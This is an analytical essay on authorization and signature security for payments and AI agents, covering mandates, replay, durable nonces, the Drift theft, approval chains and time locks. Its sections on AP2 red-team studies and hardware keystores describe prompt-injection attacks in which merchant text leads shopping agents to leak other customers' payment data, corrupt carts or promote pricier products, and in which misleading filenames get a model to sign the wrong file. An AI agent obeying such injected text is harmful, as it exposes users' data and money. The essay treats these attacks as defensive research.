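On Ethereum, the owner cancels a delegation by signing a new one to the zero address, which contains no program. This is little use once the private key has leaked, because the thief can delegate again, so the owner has to abandon the account. An account's current delegation can also mislead an investigator. Huang and colleagues had to search the full history because they found attackers who switched their own accounts to a harmless program after a theft.

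Many signing rights outlast their purpose because nobody is responsible for revoking them. An expiry date would have removed the forgotten permission at Ronin months before the attackers used it. If the company doesn't know when a right should end, it can set an early expiry date and require someone to request an extension. It can also list all live grants once a month and include them when it calculates the authority cut, since a forgotten signing right counts as much as one still in use.

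## Actions beyond the signed scope

The sixth premise of the security argument is that the payment leaving the account is the one the officers signed. The action hash supports this, but an action can still go beyond what the signers meant to allow if the hash omits a detail, the paying program interprets a signed detail differently from the signers, or the limits they signed were too loose.

### Details the signature leaves out

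In March 2026, the security firm Zellic reviewed the code of Relay Protocol, a service that moves money between blockchains, and found that an omitted detail put customers' deposits at risk. Quentin explains the flaw in *Eight Bytes to Burn a Bridge*.

A customer sends bitcoin to an address that Relay creates for the order. Anyone can then ask a Relay program to forward the deposit to Relay's main account. The program has no access to the Bitcoin blockchain, so it relies on the requester to state the deposit's size. It subtracts a fee, prepares the transaction and sends only the transaction's hash to a signing network whose members jointly control the key. The network signs any hash it receives and can't recover the transaction from the hash.

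Bitcoin transactions don't state a fee. The miner who records a transaction keeps whatever the deposit holds beyond the amounts paid out. Suppose a customer has deposited 1,000,000 satoshis (0.01 bitcoin), and an attacker tells the program that the deposit is 10,000. The program subtracts 2,690 for the fee and forwards 7,310. The miner gets the rest:

1,000,000 − 7,310 = 992,690 satoshis

The Bitcoin network would accept this transaction because Relay used an old address format, in which the signature doesn't cover the amount being spent.

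| Address format | In use since | Signature covers the amount being spent |
|---|---|---|
| P2PKH (Relay's original choice) | About 2009 | No |
| P2WPKH | 2017 | Yes |
| P2TR | 2021 | Yes |

Quentin prepared the same transaction with both deposit sizes and got identical hashes, so one signature was valid for both. An attacker couldn't have sent the money to himself, because Relay's program fixes the recipient. Only a miner, or someone sharing fees with one, could have profited, but anyone could have destroyed a deposit. Quentin reports testing the flaw but no actual theft.

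Zellic suggested either letting only authorized callers request transfers or switching to a transaction format in which the signature covers the amount. Relay chose the second option and switched to P2WPKH. If a request gives a false amount, the Bitcoin network now rejects the resulting signature, because it checks signatures against the real amount. Adding members to the signing network would not have helped, since they would all have signed the same hash.

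The finance company would make a similar mistake if its action hash covered the number 40,000 but not the currency. Anyone who could change euros to pounds would get a larger payment under the same two signatures. Default values are also easy to overlook. If a request doesn't name the account to pay from and the payment program picks one, the officers never approved that choice. The safest rule is to hash the whole request and have the payment program use only the values in it.

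### One document, two readings

Many web services exchange data as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. Suppose the officers sign this request:

`{"recipient": "Office Supplier", "amount": 4000, "amount": 40000}`

The name "amount" appears twice. Many programs keep the last value, some keep the first, and others reject the document. If the officers' app keeps the first and the bank connection keeps the last, both officers approve 4,000 euros but 40,000 leave the account. The hash still matches because the document hasn't changed.

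Large numbers can cause the same problem, because many programs store JSON numbers in a form that is exact for whole numbers only up to 2⁵³, or 9007199254740992. Account number 9007199254740993 would be rounded to 9007199254740992, and the money would go to a different account. Account numbers should therefore be written as text.

A canonical encoding allows only one way of writing each document. UCP, a shopping protocol that works alongside Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), requires one called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. It sorts the names, removes optional spaces and writes each number in a single form. The requests `{"currency": "EUR", "amount": 4e4}` and `{"amount":40000, "currency":"EUR"}` both become

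`{"amount":40000,"currency":"EUR"}`

and therefore have the same hash. The scheme doesn't permit repeated names, but the program has to look for them in the original text. If it first reads the document in a way that silently drops one of the two amounts, the canonical version will look perfectly clean. After the check, everyone should work from the canonical copy, as in the reference design of Kodathala and colleagues.

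In AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the merchant signs the order as one string of characters, and the hash covers that exact string, so nobody has to reproduce it. Two programs could still interpret the string differently.

With either approach, two programs can still interpret the same number differently. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives 100.50. A longer example in the same document uses 20000 for a limit of 200 dollars. A developer who followed the short example would read that as 20,000 dollars. The rule for repeated payments is also ambiguous. It allows a payment if the maximum number is greater than or equal to "the current occurrences", which may or may not include the payment under review. With a maximum of 12, one program could allow 12 payments and another 13.

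These look like drafting errors in a new specification, and they are easy to fix. A field called `amount_cents` is harder to misread than one called `max`. Developers can also share a set of test documents and check that all their programs reach the same decision on each one.

### Eight payments of 5,000 euros

Even if every program reads the assistant's grant the same way, the grant may allow too much. An attacker who controls the assistant wants to send 40,000 euros to his own account. A single payment would need signatures from two officers, so he has the assistant make eight payments of 5,000 euros. Each is within the limit, and each has its own action hash and a valid signature from the assistant. No officer has signed anything since one of them created the grant.

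The quorum for large payments therefore protects only payments that an attacker can't split. The officer can close this gap by adding limits that apply across payments.

| Added limit | Effect on the eight payments | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 euros in total per week | Stops the third and all later ones | 10,000 euros to the attacker |
| Three payments per week | Stops the fourth and all later ones | 15,000 euros to the attacker |
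| List of permitted recipients | Stops all eight if the attacker's account isn't listed | 40,000 euros to a listed supplier for goods nobody ordered |
| All three limits | Stops all eight | 10,000 euros to a listed supplier for goods nobody ordered |

With a limit of L per payment, at most k payments and a total budget of B, the most that can leave the account is

min(B, k·L)

Limiting the number of payments therefore does not lower the maximum loss when the budget is below k·L. It can still reduce total fees if an agent makes many tiny payments that each carry a fee.

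If the officer renews the grant every week and the total restarts on Monday, the assistant can spend 10,000 euros just before midnight on Sunday and another 10,000 just after. The verifier can prevent this by adding up the previous seven days' spending at every payment. An attacker can also get around a limit on each grant by spreading payments over several grants. If each of the three officers lets an assistant spend 10,000 euros a week, a single supplier can receive 30,000. To catch this, the verifier could keep a second total for each recipient across all grants.

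### Exact approvals and open mandates

The officers' approval of the 40,000 euros covers one specific payment, while the assistant's grant lets it choose from a range of payments. AP2 supports both kinds of approval. Its first version had intent, cart and payment mandates, and many descriptions still use these names. Version 0.2, from April 2026, has checkout and payment mandates, each of which can be open or closed. FARIGATE, which sells software that checks these mandates, also describes them this way. The open checkout mandate roughly corresponds to the old intent mandate, and the closed one to the cart mandate.

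A closed mandate authorizes one exact order. When the user is present, the merchant signs the final order, and the user sees it on a screen that no language model controls. The user then approves two closed mandates, one for the merchant and one for the payment companies. Both contain the hash of the signed order, so neither matches an order with a different price or different goods.

An open mandate lets an agent buy something while the user is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The user signs these conditions together with the agent's public key. When tickets become available, the agent signs closed mandates with its own key, and the merchant and the payment companies check them against the user's conditions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks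 to run in ordinary code, even where a language model handles the rest of the conversation.

The conditions can set a range for each payment, a total budget, the number and frequency of payments, and the permitted merchants. They can also list acceptable items and quantities. If they do, the order must contain everything on the list and nothing else.

An open mandate for one purchase should not be used to pay for two. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* makes this depend partly on the shopping agent, which must not sign a second order before receiving proof that the merchant or payment company rejected the first. The document assigns this duty to the "non-deterministic" part of the agent, its language model. Payment companies may refuse overlapping orders but are not required to. If an attacker has manipulated the model, that optional check may be the only protection left.

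### Red-team studies of AP2

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. They rely on the signed conditions to limit what a manipulated agent can do.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested an early AP2 shopping agent in user-present mode. In one attack, text in the product data pushed an item up the agent's ranking. In another, a malicious user got the agent to reveal a different customer's data. Louck, Dvir and Stulman point out in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) that the study covered ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes, and had no attack-free runs for comparison. It therefore shows that such attacks are possible but gives little evidence of how often they succeed.

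Louck and colleagues ran larger tests on version 0.2, using Google's sample agent for users who are present and a database of 51 fictional customers. The attacker was a merchant who could write anything in product descriptions.

| What the merchant's text aimed to achieve | Model | Scenarios | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
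| Corrupt the cart, for example with an extra item or a changed price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Make the agent recommend a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

The lookup and cart attacks gave the agent instructions, but to promote the expensive product, the merchant only had to make a false claim, such as that the cheaper one had been discontinued. Training a model to ignore instructions in product descriptions does not address such a claim, because it contains no instruction.

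The rates depend heavily on the wording and the model. Louck and colleagues reworded the attacks over three rounds. The lookup attack succeeded in 32% of cases in the first round, and the cart attack in 14%. False claims about products worked 23.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. No human shoppers took part, so the figures cover what the agents did or proposed. Some users might have noticed the wrong item before approving the order.

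No signed condition could have stopped the lookup attack, because the agent looks up payment methods before any mandate for the purchase exists. The wallet has to prevent it by returning only the logged-in customer's payment methods.

Google's sample agent for users who are present leaves the conditions empty, so Louck and colleagues checked the manipulated outcomes of a further experiment with 27 models against the conditions in Google's other sample agent. Those conditions are a list of payees and a maximum amount.

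| Manipulation | Cases | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to the attacker | 634 | The payee list stopped all of them |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum at the requested price stopped all of them |
| More expensive product promoted | 567 | A tight maximum stopped all of them, but a generous budget let them through |
| Extra item added at an unchanged total | 597 | The maximum stopped none of them |

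This was a calculation from recorded results. Louck and colleagues have not yet tested the other sample agent live against false product claims. AP2's item list should catch the extra items, but only if the user's mandate includes that list. Louck and colleagues' defence catches the extra items by comparing the cart with the products and prices the agent saw.

A cart that contains a genuine product at its listed price passes all such comparisons. The checks therefore accepted all 68 carts in which a false claim had led the agent to the more expensive product. A proposed rule for these cases is to ask the user whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product in which the user had not stated a budget.

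If the user has stated a budget, the rule triggers no question. Louck and colleagues argue that this removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. That seems too optimistic, because a merchant could then promote any product within the budget and the user would get no warning.

*Beyond the Mandate* covers more kinds of attack in less statistical depth. It lists 48 threats to version 0.2 and rates eight of them as high in at least one type of deployment. No complete public deployment existed, so the researchers built one and demonstrated all eight in five attacks. They require every cumulative limit to hold whenever an agent reuses an open mandate. But they don't assume the limits express what the user wanted, and the tests by Louck and colleagues support that caution.

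### Mandato's grants

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and compares every call with a signed mandate. A mandate contains grants of the form

g = (τ, Π, κ, q)

where τ names the tool, Π lists conditions on the call, κ is the degree of human oversight and q is an optional quota. For the assistant, τ could be the payment tool, Π an amount of up to 5,000 euros and a recipient on the company's list, and q 10,000 euros a week. The value of κ decides whether the program carries out a matching call at once, asks a person or refuses. The conditions can use only simple tests, such as ranges and lists, so that an auditor can follow each decision. No language model takes part in it.

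Even simple tests can give the wrong result when combined. Under Racioppi's decision rule, the program permits a call as soon as any one grant allows it automatically. If the company keeps the general payment grant and adds a second one that forbids payments to a certain supplier, the general grant would still allow those payments. To block them, the company would have to remove the supplier from the general grant's list of recipients.

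Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports a plan for evaluating it but no results. He plans to measure how much the checks slow down each call, whether the log stays complete when parts of the system crash, and how many of the rules that pilot customers need fit into the simple conditions. The last measurement may be the most useful for judging scope, because a company has to loosen any rule that doesn't fit or send the decision to a person. Racioppi also hasn't settled how delegation affects quotas, so a company can't assume that Mandato would stop an assistant from passing its full budget to each of ten other agents.

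### Content known in advance

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) keep an agent's signing key inside a hardware device so that the agent cannot leak it. A manipulated agent can still ask the device to sign the wrong thing. Their defence against this depends on whether the content to be signed exists before the agent starts work.

In one variant, a programmer has already reviewed a software patch and asks the agent to apply it unchanged. She registers the patch's hash through a channel the agent can't use, and the system won't sign anything with a different hash. In the other, she asks the agent to find a bug and fix it. The fix doesn't exist yet, so its hash can't be registered in advance, and a person has to approve the result.

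Sambrook and Sovio gave three models hidden instructions to sign a different document or reveal the key. Of 144 attacks, 18.1% succeeded without defences, and none succeeded when the hash was registered in advance and the key was kept in hardware. This was predictable, since a different document has a different hash and there was no key file to reveal, but it confirms that the code works. They excluded a fourth model from the total because it followed almost none of the instructions even without the defences.

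When nobody has registered a hash, a language model first compares the request with the user's instructions. The model is given the file's name but not its contents. In one test, the user wanted to sign `contract.txt` and the attacker tried to substitute `appendix_b.txt`. None of the 60 trials ended with the wrong file signed. When the substitute was named `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, the model approved it in all 60 trials.

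Given the open-ended task of processing an inbox and signing whatever needed signing, the model approved all 264 signing requests. Only the rule that a person must confirm such requests stopped the attacks. The attack tests counted an attack as blocked once the system had referred it to a person, while in the tests with legitimate tasks, the system approved such referrals automatically. The good results in both sets of tests therefore assume a reviewer who never makes a mistake, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment did make mistakes.

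Even an exact approval can't cover details that don't exist yet. For software changes, Sambrook and Sovio's system signs the files and the programmer's message, but not the time or the previous version the change builds on. The finance company knows the details of a 40,000-euro invoice in advance, so its officers can sign the exact invoice. When the assistant shops for chairs, it could choose them freely and then submit the finished order for an exact approval. This is slower, but it lets the officer decide on an actual order.

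### Why a purpose is harder to check than an amount

Suppose the officer's grant lets the assistant spend 5,000 euros "to furnish the new office". Checking the amount takes one comparison, and every correct program gets the same answer. To check the purpose, the verifier would need to know how many people will work there, what they already have, and whether the goods match their description. The payment request contains little of this information, and some of it comes from the seller.

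An attacker looks for a payment that the signed limits allow but that doesn't serve the company's purpose. Tighter limits leave him fewer options, but they usually block some useful payments too. AP2's conditions bound the damage in the sense that the budget caps the loss whatever the attacker tells the agent. They don't ensure that the company gets anything it needs for the money.

Mandato records the purpose as text in every log entry but does not evaluate it. Racioppi explicitly excludes misuse that satisfies all the conditions. The logged purpose could still help an auditor later find out why the assistant bought a sofa.

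Louck and colleagues tried to compare meanings automatically. One of their programs measures how similar the user's request is to the signed cart. If the request names only a type of product, every specific product gets a low score, so a threshold strict enough to catch attacks would also reject many legitimate carts. Another program searches product descriptions for suspicious instructions. It flagged 12% of harmless cases in one test, and attackers who could see its verdicts got 79% of their cart-corrupting instructions past it by rewording them. A language model acting as the judge can consider more context, but Sambrook and Sovio's test with file names shows how an attacker can exploit what the judge reads.

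The most practical solution is to turn the purpose into conditions that a program can check. In the concert example, the $1,000 becomes a maximum amount, but AP2 has no condition for "near the main stage", so someone has to translate that into a list of acceptable tickets. If the agent writes this list after reading the seller's descriptions, a dishonest seller can influence it. The user should check the list against a seating plan from another source before signing.

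The officer could likewise replace "to furnish the new office" with twelve desks and twelve chairs from two named suppliers, for at most 4,800 euros in total. The verifier can enforce each of these terms. The officer still has to decide whether the office needs twelve desks, but she can do so before the assistant reads any product descriptions.

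## Old, early and repeated signatures

The seventh premise of the security argument is that an approval is still current when the verifier acts on it. Checking the signature doesn't show this, because a signature from last year passes the same check as one from this morning.

Suppose an officer signs the approval for the 40,000 euros on Monday, but the signed data gives the time as Wednesday at ten. The supplier changes banks on Thursday, and the agent submits the approval on Friday. The verifier can read the stated time and check its own clock, but it cannot determine from the signature that the officer signed on Monday. It can detect the change of bank only by looking up the supplier again.

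### When an officer really signed

The stated time is a field in the signed data, and whoever prepares the request can enter any time there. Values that nobody could know in advance give better evidence of when the officer signed. If the verifier picks a random nonce at 10:00 and at 10:04 receives a signature that covers it, the officer signed within those four minutes, whatever time the request states.

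The Solana blockchain builds a similar limit into ordinary transactions. Each one must include the hash of a recent block, so the signature can't be older than that block. Validators, the computers that run the network, accept only the 151 most recent block hashes. According to OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025), a signed transaction therefore expires after about 60 to 90 seconds.

### Replay

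An attacker who can't forge a signature may be able to reuse a genuine one. Neodyme's *Nonce Upon a Time, or a Total Loss of Funds* gives the example of someone who signs a sale of 10 SOL, Solana's currency. If anyone could resubmit the signed sale, they could repeat it until the account was empty.

Solana transactions expire, so validators can refuse repeated signatures by remembering only the recent ones. When Neodyme, a security firm, wrote about the problem, Solana had already handled over 150 billion transactions, and the signatures alone took up more than 4 terabytes. *EIP-8266* (Wahrstätter and lightclient, 2026) proposes the same combination of deadlines and temporary records for some Ethereum transactions. Once a transaction's deadline has passed, the network can reuse the space that recorded it. A finance company makes few enough payments to keep its records forever, but if it deletes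 any, it must wait until the approvals have expired.

A signature can also be replayed on a different system. If the officers use the same keys in the company's test system and its real one, an approval they signed during a training exercise could release real money. The signed data should therefore name the system that may accept it.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
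| Nonce in the signed data | Confusion between two otherwise identical payments, such as two months' rent | Repeated use, unless the verifier records which nonces it has accepted |
| Record of used nonces | A second use at the same verifier | A first use that comes months late, or use at a verifier with a separate record |
| Expiry time | Any use after the deadline | Repeated use before the deadline |
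| Name of the accepting system | Use in any other system | Repeated or late use in the right system |

A record of used nonces can fail if two copies of an approval arrive at the same moment. Two processes may both look up the nonce, find it unused and pay. To prevent this, the verifier must look up the nonce and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Schrock's EP-QUORUM guarantees at-most-once use only "within its atomic consumption domain". If the company ran verifiers in Frankfurt and Dublin with separate records, each could make the payment once.

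A failed payment should use up its nonce too. Neodyme imagines someone who types 10,000 SOL instead of 10, and the payment fails because the account doesn't hold that much. If the nonce stayed valid, anyone who had kept the transaction could resubmit it years later, when the account held enough. Solana therefore replaces the nonce before it executes the transaction and keeps the new value even if execution fails.

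This exception once caused a far worse problem. Solana normally undoes all of a failed transaction's changes, but in November 2020 Neodyme found that the software kept them, including forbidden ones, if the transaction used a stored nonce. An attacker could have written anything to any account on Solana. The developers fixed the flaw promptly after Neodyme reported it.

Failures are harder to handle when a bank is involved. If the connection drops during the payment, the verifier can't determine whether the money has left. Marking the nonce as used before contacting the bank prevents a double payment but may leave the supplier unpaid. The verifier can send a unique payment number with the request and use it later to look up the payment's status at the bank. If the money never left, the officers can sign again.

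### Signatures kept for later

A limit of 90 seconds is too short for some users. Anza's *Durable Transaction Nonces* mentions custodians, who may need longer to produce a signature. Others keep their keys on a computer with no internet connection and have to carry the signature across. Solana offers both groups durable nonces. The user stores a nonce in an account on the blockchain and signs a transaction that contains it in place of the recent hash. The transaction stays valid until someone replaces the stored nonce, either by submitting the transaction or by deliberately advancing the nonce.

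Only the nonce account's designated authority can advance the nonce. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) points out that a signer who changes her mind depends on that authority to cancel her signature. If the attacker is the authority, she can't rely on the nonce being advanced to cancel it.

OtterSec had warned about stored signatures on 22 February 2025, the day after the Bybit theft. In a post on how a team could sign safely if its members couldn't see what they were signing, it suggested first checking that no member had a nonce account. In *Solana multisig security*, a corrected version of the post, Chen explains that this check is not enough because an attacker can have a member sign a transaction that uses the attacker's own nonce account, which a search for the member's accounts won't find.

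In Chen's solution, the member checks that her device shows her own key paying the transaction fee. If it does and she has no nonce account, the transaction can't use a durable nonce. She then signs and submits it, and the team waits two minutes for anything else she may have signed to expire. If nothing unexpected appears on the blockchain, the next member signs. The team should therefore notice a bad transaction before a second member has signed. The team needs a trustworthy view of the blockchain, and each extra member adds two minutes.

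### The Drift theft

Drift is an exchange on Solana where people trade with borrowed money. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could approve a change to its settings, and the change could take effect at once. On 1 April 2026, attackers used signatures from two members to take over the exchange. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports that Drift put the loss at about $280 million and blamed "a novel attack involving durable nonces". However, OtterSec had described the danger 13 months before the attack.

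Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) traces the preparations back to autumn 2025. People posing as a trading firm met Drift's staff at conferences, joined working sessions and deposited over $1 million of their own money. Drift later attributed the theft to a North Korean group. BlockSec summarizes Drift's timeline of the final days:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Four durable nonce accounts appear, two linked to council members and two under the attackers' control |
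| 27 March | Drift moves to a new council configuration because a member has changed, which invalidates the signatures collected so far |
| By 30 March | A further nonce account appears, linked to a member of the new council |
| 1 April | Drift makes a test withdrawal, and about a minute later the attackers submit two transactions that council members had signed in advance |

The first of the two transactions created a proposal to hand over control of the exchange and recorded one approval. The second followed about two seconds later, added the other approval and carried out the proposal. The attackers then made Drift accept a nearly worthless token of their own as collateral, gave the token a false price and raised the withdrawal limits. They used this collateral to withdraw real assets 31 times in about 12 minutes.

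According to BlockSec, nobody had stolen the members' keys. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, quotes Drift's phrase "transaction misrepresentation", which suggests that the members were wrong about what they were signing. Durable nonces made that mistake much more useful to the attackers. With ordinary transactions, the attackers could still have tricked one member into creating and approving the proposal, and a second into approving it a few days later. But the first approval would have had to reach the blockchain within about 90 seconds, and anyone could then have seen a proposal to hand over the exchange. Stored signatures let the attackers keep both approvals hidden until the last two seconds.

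The council change of 27 March shows that cancelling old signatures can set attackers back without stopping them. It made the signatures they had collected useless, though Drift had not intended this, but they had new ones within about three days. BlockSec suggests that the change may even have helped the attackers, because members expect unusual administrative requests at such a time. QuillAudits, which audits blockchain software, argues that monitoring for new nonce accounts linked to members would have raised an alarm days before the theft. That seems right for the accounts in Drift's timeline but, as Chen's correction implies, the attackers could have avoided this alarm by using only nonce accounts of their own.

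Analyses differ on several details:

- **The sum.** BlockSec calculates a loss of $285,279,417.69 from the attackers' withdrawal account. SecurityWeek cites an estimate of $286 million by the tracing company Elliptic.
- **The last nonce account.** Drift's timeline has it by 30 March, while Four Pillars puts it one day before the theft.
- **The takeover.** SecurityWeek reports that the attackers controlled an administrator key five hours before the theft and emptied the vaults within seconds. BlockSec's version is more convincing, because it identifies the two transactions that transferred control at about 16:05 UTC.
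- **The missing delay.** TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* claims that the change of 27 March removed an earlier waiting period. BlockSec mentions only that there was none at the time of the theft.

If Drift's timeline includes every nonce account the attackers used, the signatures were at most nine days old. Those that worked were probably no more than five days old, because they had to fit the new council. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* reports that the attackers had the transactions signed months in advance, which is hard to reconcile with durable nonces. A signature must cover the stored nonce, which Solana derives from a recent block, so nobody can sign before that nonce exists. The attackers spent the months of preparation gaining the members' trust.

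Solana's documentation now warns that durable nonces may be deprecated. Solana Foundation's *Solana Changelog* (2026) describes an experimental replacement that also ensures each stored transaction runs only once. That prevents replay, but it wouldn't have helped Drift, where the attackers used each signature once. To stop that kind of attack, a replacement would also need an expiry date or a way for signers to cancel.

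### What an order of signatures proves

In EP-QUORUM's ordered mode, a later approver can review what the earlier ones decided. The optional chain of hashes is meant to prove that the approvers signed in order, but it did not until Schrock repaired it in September 2026.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara must approve a payment in that order. Let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be the data they sign, which includes the action hash, the approver's name and a stated time. In the old chain, each approver's data contained a hash of the previous approver's data:

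C₂ contains hash(C₁), and C₃ contains hash(C₂)

These hashes don't depend on any signature, so the coordinator can prepare all three sets of data before anyone has signed. He can then get Clara's signature on Monday, Ben's on Tuesday and Anna's on Wednesday. When he presents the approvals in the required order, all the hashes match. The stated times increase as they should, because he wrote them. Clara appears to have approved last, although she signed before the others had decided.

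In the new chain, each approver signs a hash of the previous approval as a whole, including its signature. If S₁ stands for C₁ together with Anna's signature, and S₂ for C₂ together with Ben's, then

C₂ contains link(S₁), and C₃ contains link(S₂)

where link(S) = SHA-256(D ‖ JCS(S)). SHA-256 is a standard hash function, JCS puts the approval into canonical form, and D is a fixed label that keeps a hash made for some other purpose from passing as a link.

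1. Anna signs C₁, which contains no link because she is first.
2. Software computes the link from Anna's complete approval and puts it into C₂, which Ben signs.
3. Software does the same with Ben's approval, and Clara signs C₃.

Clara can no longer sign first, because C₃ has to contain a hash of Ben's signature, which nobody can know until he has signed. Ben has to wait for Anna for the same reason. If someone replaces Anna's signature with a different valid one on the same data, its hash changes, and Ben and Clara have to sign again. The order is therefore certain as long as nobody can forge signatures or find two approvals with the same hash.

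Relabelling an old chain can't turn it into a new one, because the approvers never signed the new links. The verifier must take the requirement for a chain, like the rest of the policy, from its own copy.

The new chain proves the order of the signatures but not their dates. Suppose Anna signs on 1 June, Ben on 15 June and Clara on 30 June, but the coordinator gives the times as 30 June at 10:00, 10:05 and 10:10. The links are correct, and the stated times increase and fit within EP-QUORUM's default 15-minute window. Schrock intended the window to limit how long an attacker who has some approvals can work on the remaining approvers. But the verifier checks the window using the stated times, so it doesn't limit an attacker who controls the coordinator.

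A verifier that picks a fresh nonce for each approver and records when the signature arrives could measure the real interval. But the verifier would have to be online while the approvers sign, and an auditor who checks the approvals later would have to trust the verifier's log.

The chain is also not evidence that Ben read Anna's approval, because his phone can hash it without displaying it. It would not have stopped the attackers at Drift either, because they could have approached the two members one after the other.

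### Facts that change after approval

Even a recent signature can be out of date. Suppose the officers approve the payment on Monday and the supplier's bank details change on Wednesday. If the signed request names only the supplier, and the payment program looks up the account when it pays, a thief who has edited the supplier list gets the money. If the request contains the account number, the money goes to the account the officers approved. This stops the thief, but a supplier that really has changed banks may not get paid.

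The verifier should therefore compare the account in the signed request with the one on the supplier list just before it pays. If they differ, it should stop and ask the officers to approve again. It must not correct the account number itself, because then whoever can edit the list would decide which account gets paid.

The same recheck can confirm that the invoice is still unpaid, the officers are still entitled to sign and nobody has withdrawn a delegated grant. Schrock points out that someone who checks a quorum offline can't tell whether an approver has since left the list.

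A recheck still leaves a small gap before the payment. If the verifier checks the account at 10:00:00 and pays at 10:00:02, someone could edit the list at 10:00:01. The verifier can close the gap by copying the account number from the signed request into the payment and blocking changes to the invoice until the payment is complete.

Some changes never reach the company's records, and only a short expiry time limits the risk from these. If suppliers change banks once every T days on average, at random moments, the chance that a supplier has changed banks within t days of an approval is

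1 − e^(−t/T)

At a rate of one change every five years, the formula gives 1.6% after 30 days and about 0.0006% after 15 minutes. It covers only honest changes, since an attacker chooses when to act. At Drift, for example, the signed transactions arrived a minute after a successful test.

### Time locks

A time lock applies the delay suggested earlier for recovery keys to other approved actions, so that someone can cancel them before they take effect. Drift had no time lock. Even a one-day delay would have made the proposal to hand over Drift public a day before it took effect. Four Pillars recommends at least 48 hours for changes to an exchange's central settings, and the law firm Crowell & Moring suggests 24, 48 or 72 hours for major financial or administrative actions.

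Crowell & Moring also suggests raising low thresholds, for example to 3-of-5. At Drift, the attackers would then have needed to deceive a third member. They had spent months on the first two and replaced their lost signatures in about three days, so the higher threshold might only have delayed them. A delay would have given all five members a chance to object, including those the attackers had never approached.

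This chance is useful only if somebody is watching. About two hours after the theft began, Drift's team asked users to stop making deposits, according to Four Pillars. That would have been fast enough for a 24-hour delay, but by then the money was visibly missing, which is much harder to overlook than a pending proposal. Ronin took six days to notice that its money was gone, so a 48-hour delay might have run out before anyone looked.

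The length of the delay has to fit the company's routine. If an officer checks the list of pending payments every morning at nine, she won't see a payment added at 9:05 until almost 24 hours later, and a 24-hour lock leaves her five minutes to cancel it. An attacker can also start a 48-hour delay on Friday evening so that it ends on Sunday. Counting only working hours helps, as does automatically messaging every officer. The message must come from a system the attacker doesn't control and describe the action in terms the officers understand.

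A proposal to give an unknown address control of an exchange would probably alarm anyone who read it. Rereading a forged invoice is less likely to expose the fraud, so the company should use the waiting time for a new check, such as notifying the supplier at a contact address on file for a year.

A time lock slows action in an emergency. If an attacker is draining an account through a faulty setting, a 48-hour delay on all changes lets him continue for another 48 hours. As with suspending and restoring a delegation, the company can delay only changes that increase risk, so that lowering a spending limit takes effect at once and raising it takes two days. If the officers have to move money to safety quickly, they could send it without delay to a second company account that they named in the policy beforehand. An attacker gains little from that exception unless he also controls the second account.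 A general emergency override would be much riskier, because an attacker would only have to deceive people into using it.

Ordinary payments of 40,000 euros can usually wait a day, since many invoices allow 30 days. Office chairs at 200 euros don't need a delay.

A signature that expires after 15 minutes can't last through a two-day time lock, so the company can apply the expiry time and the time lock to different stages. The officers' signatures must reach the verifier within 15 minutes of its request. The verifier then enters the approved payment in a list that all three officers can see, where it waits for a day. After that, the verifier checks the supplier's account and the invoice again and makes the payment, or discards the approval if it can't pay within another day. An attacker who collects signatures in advance can't keep them hidden, because they expire unless he submits them, and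 submitting them puts the payment on the list.
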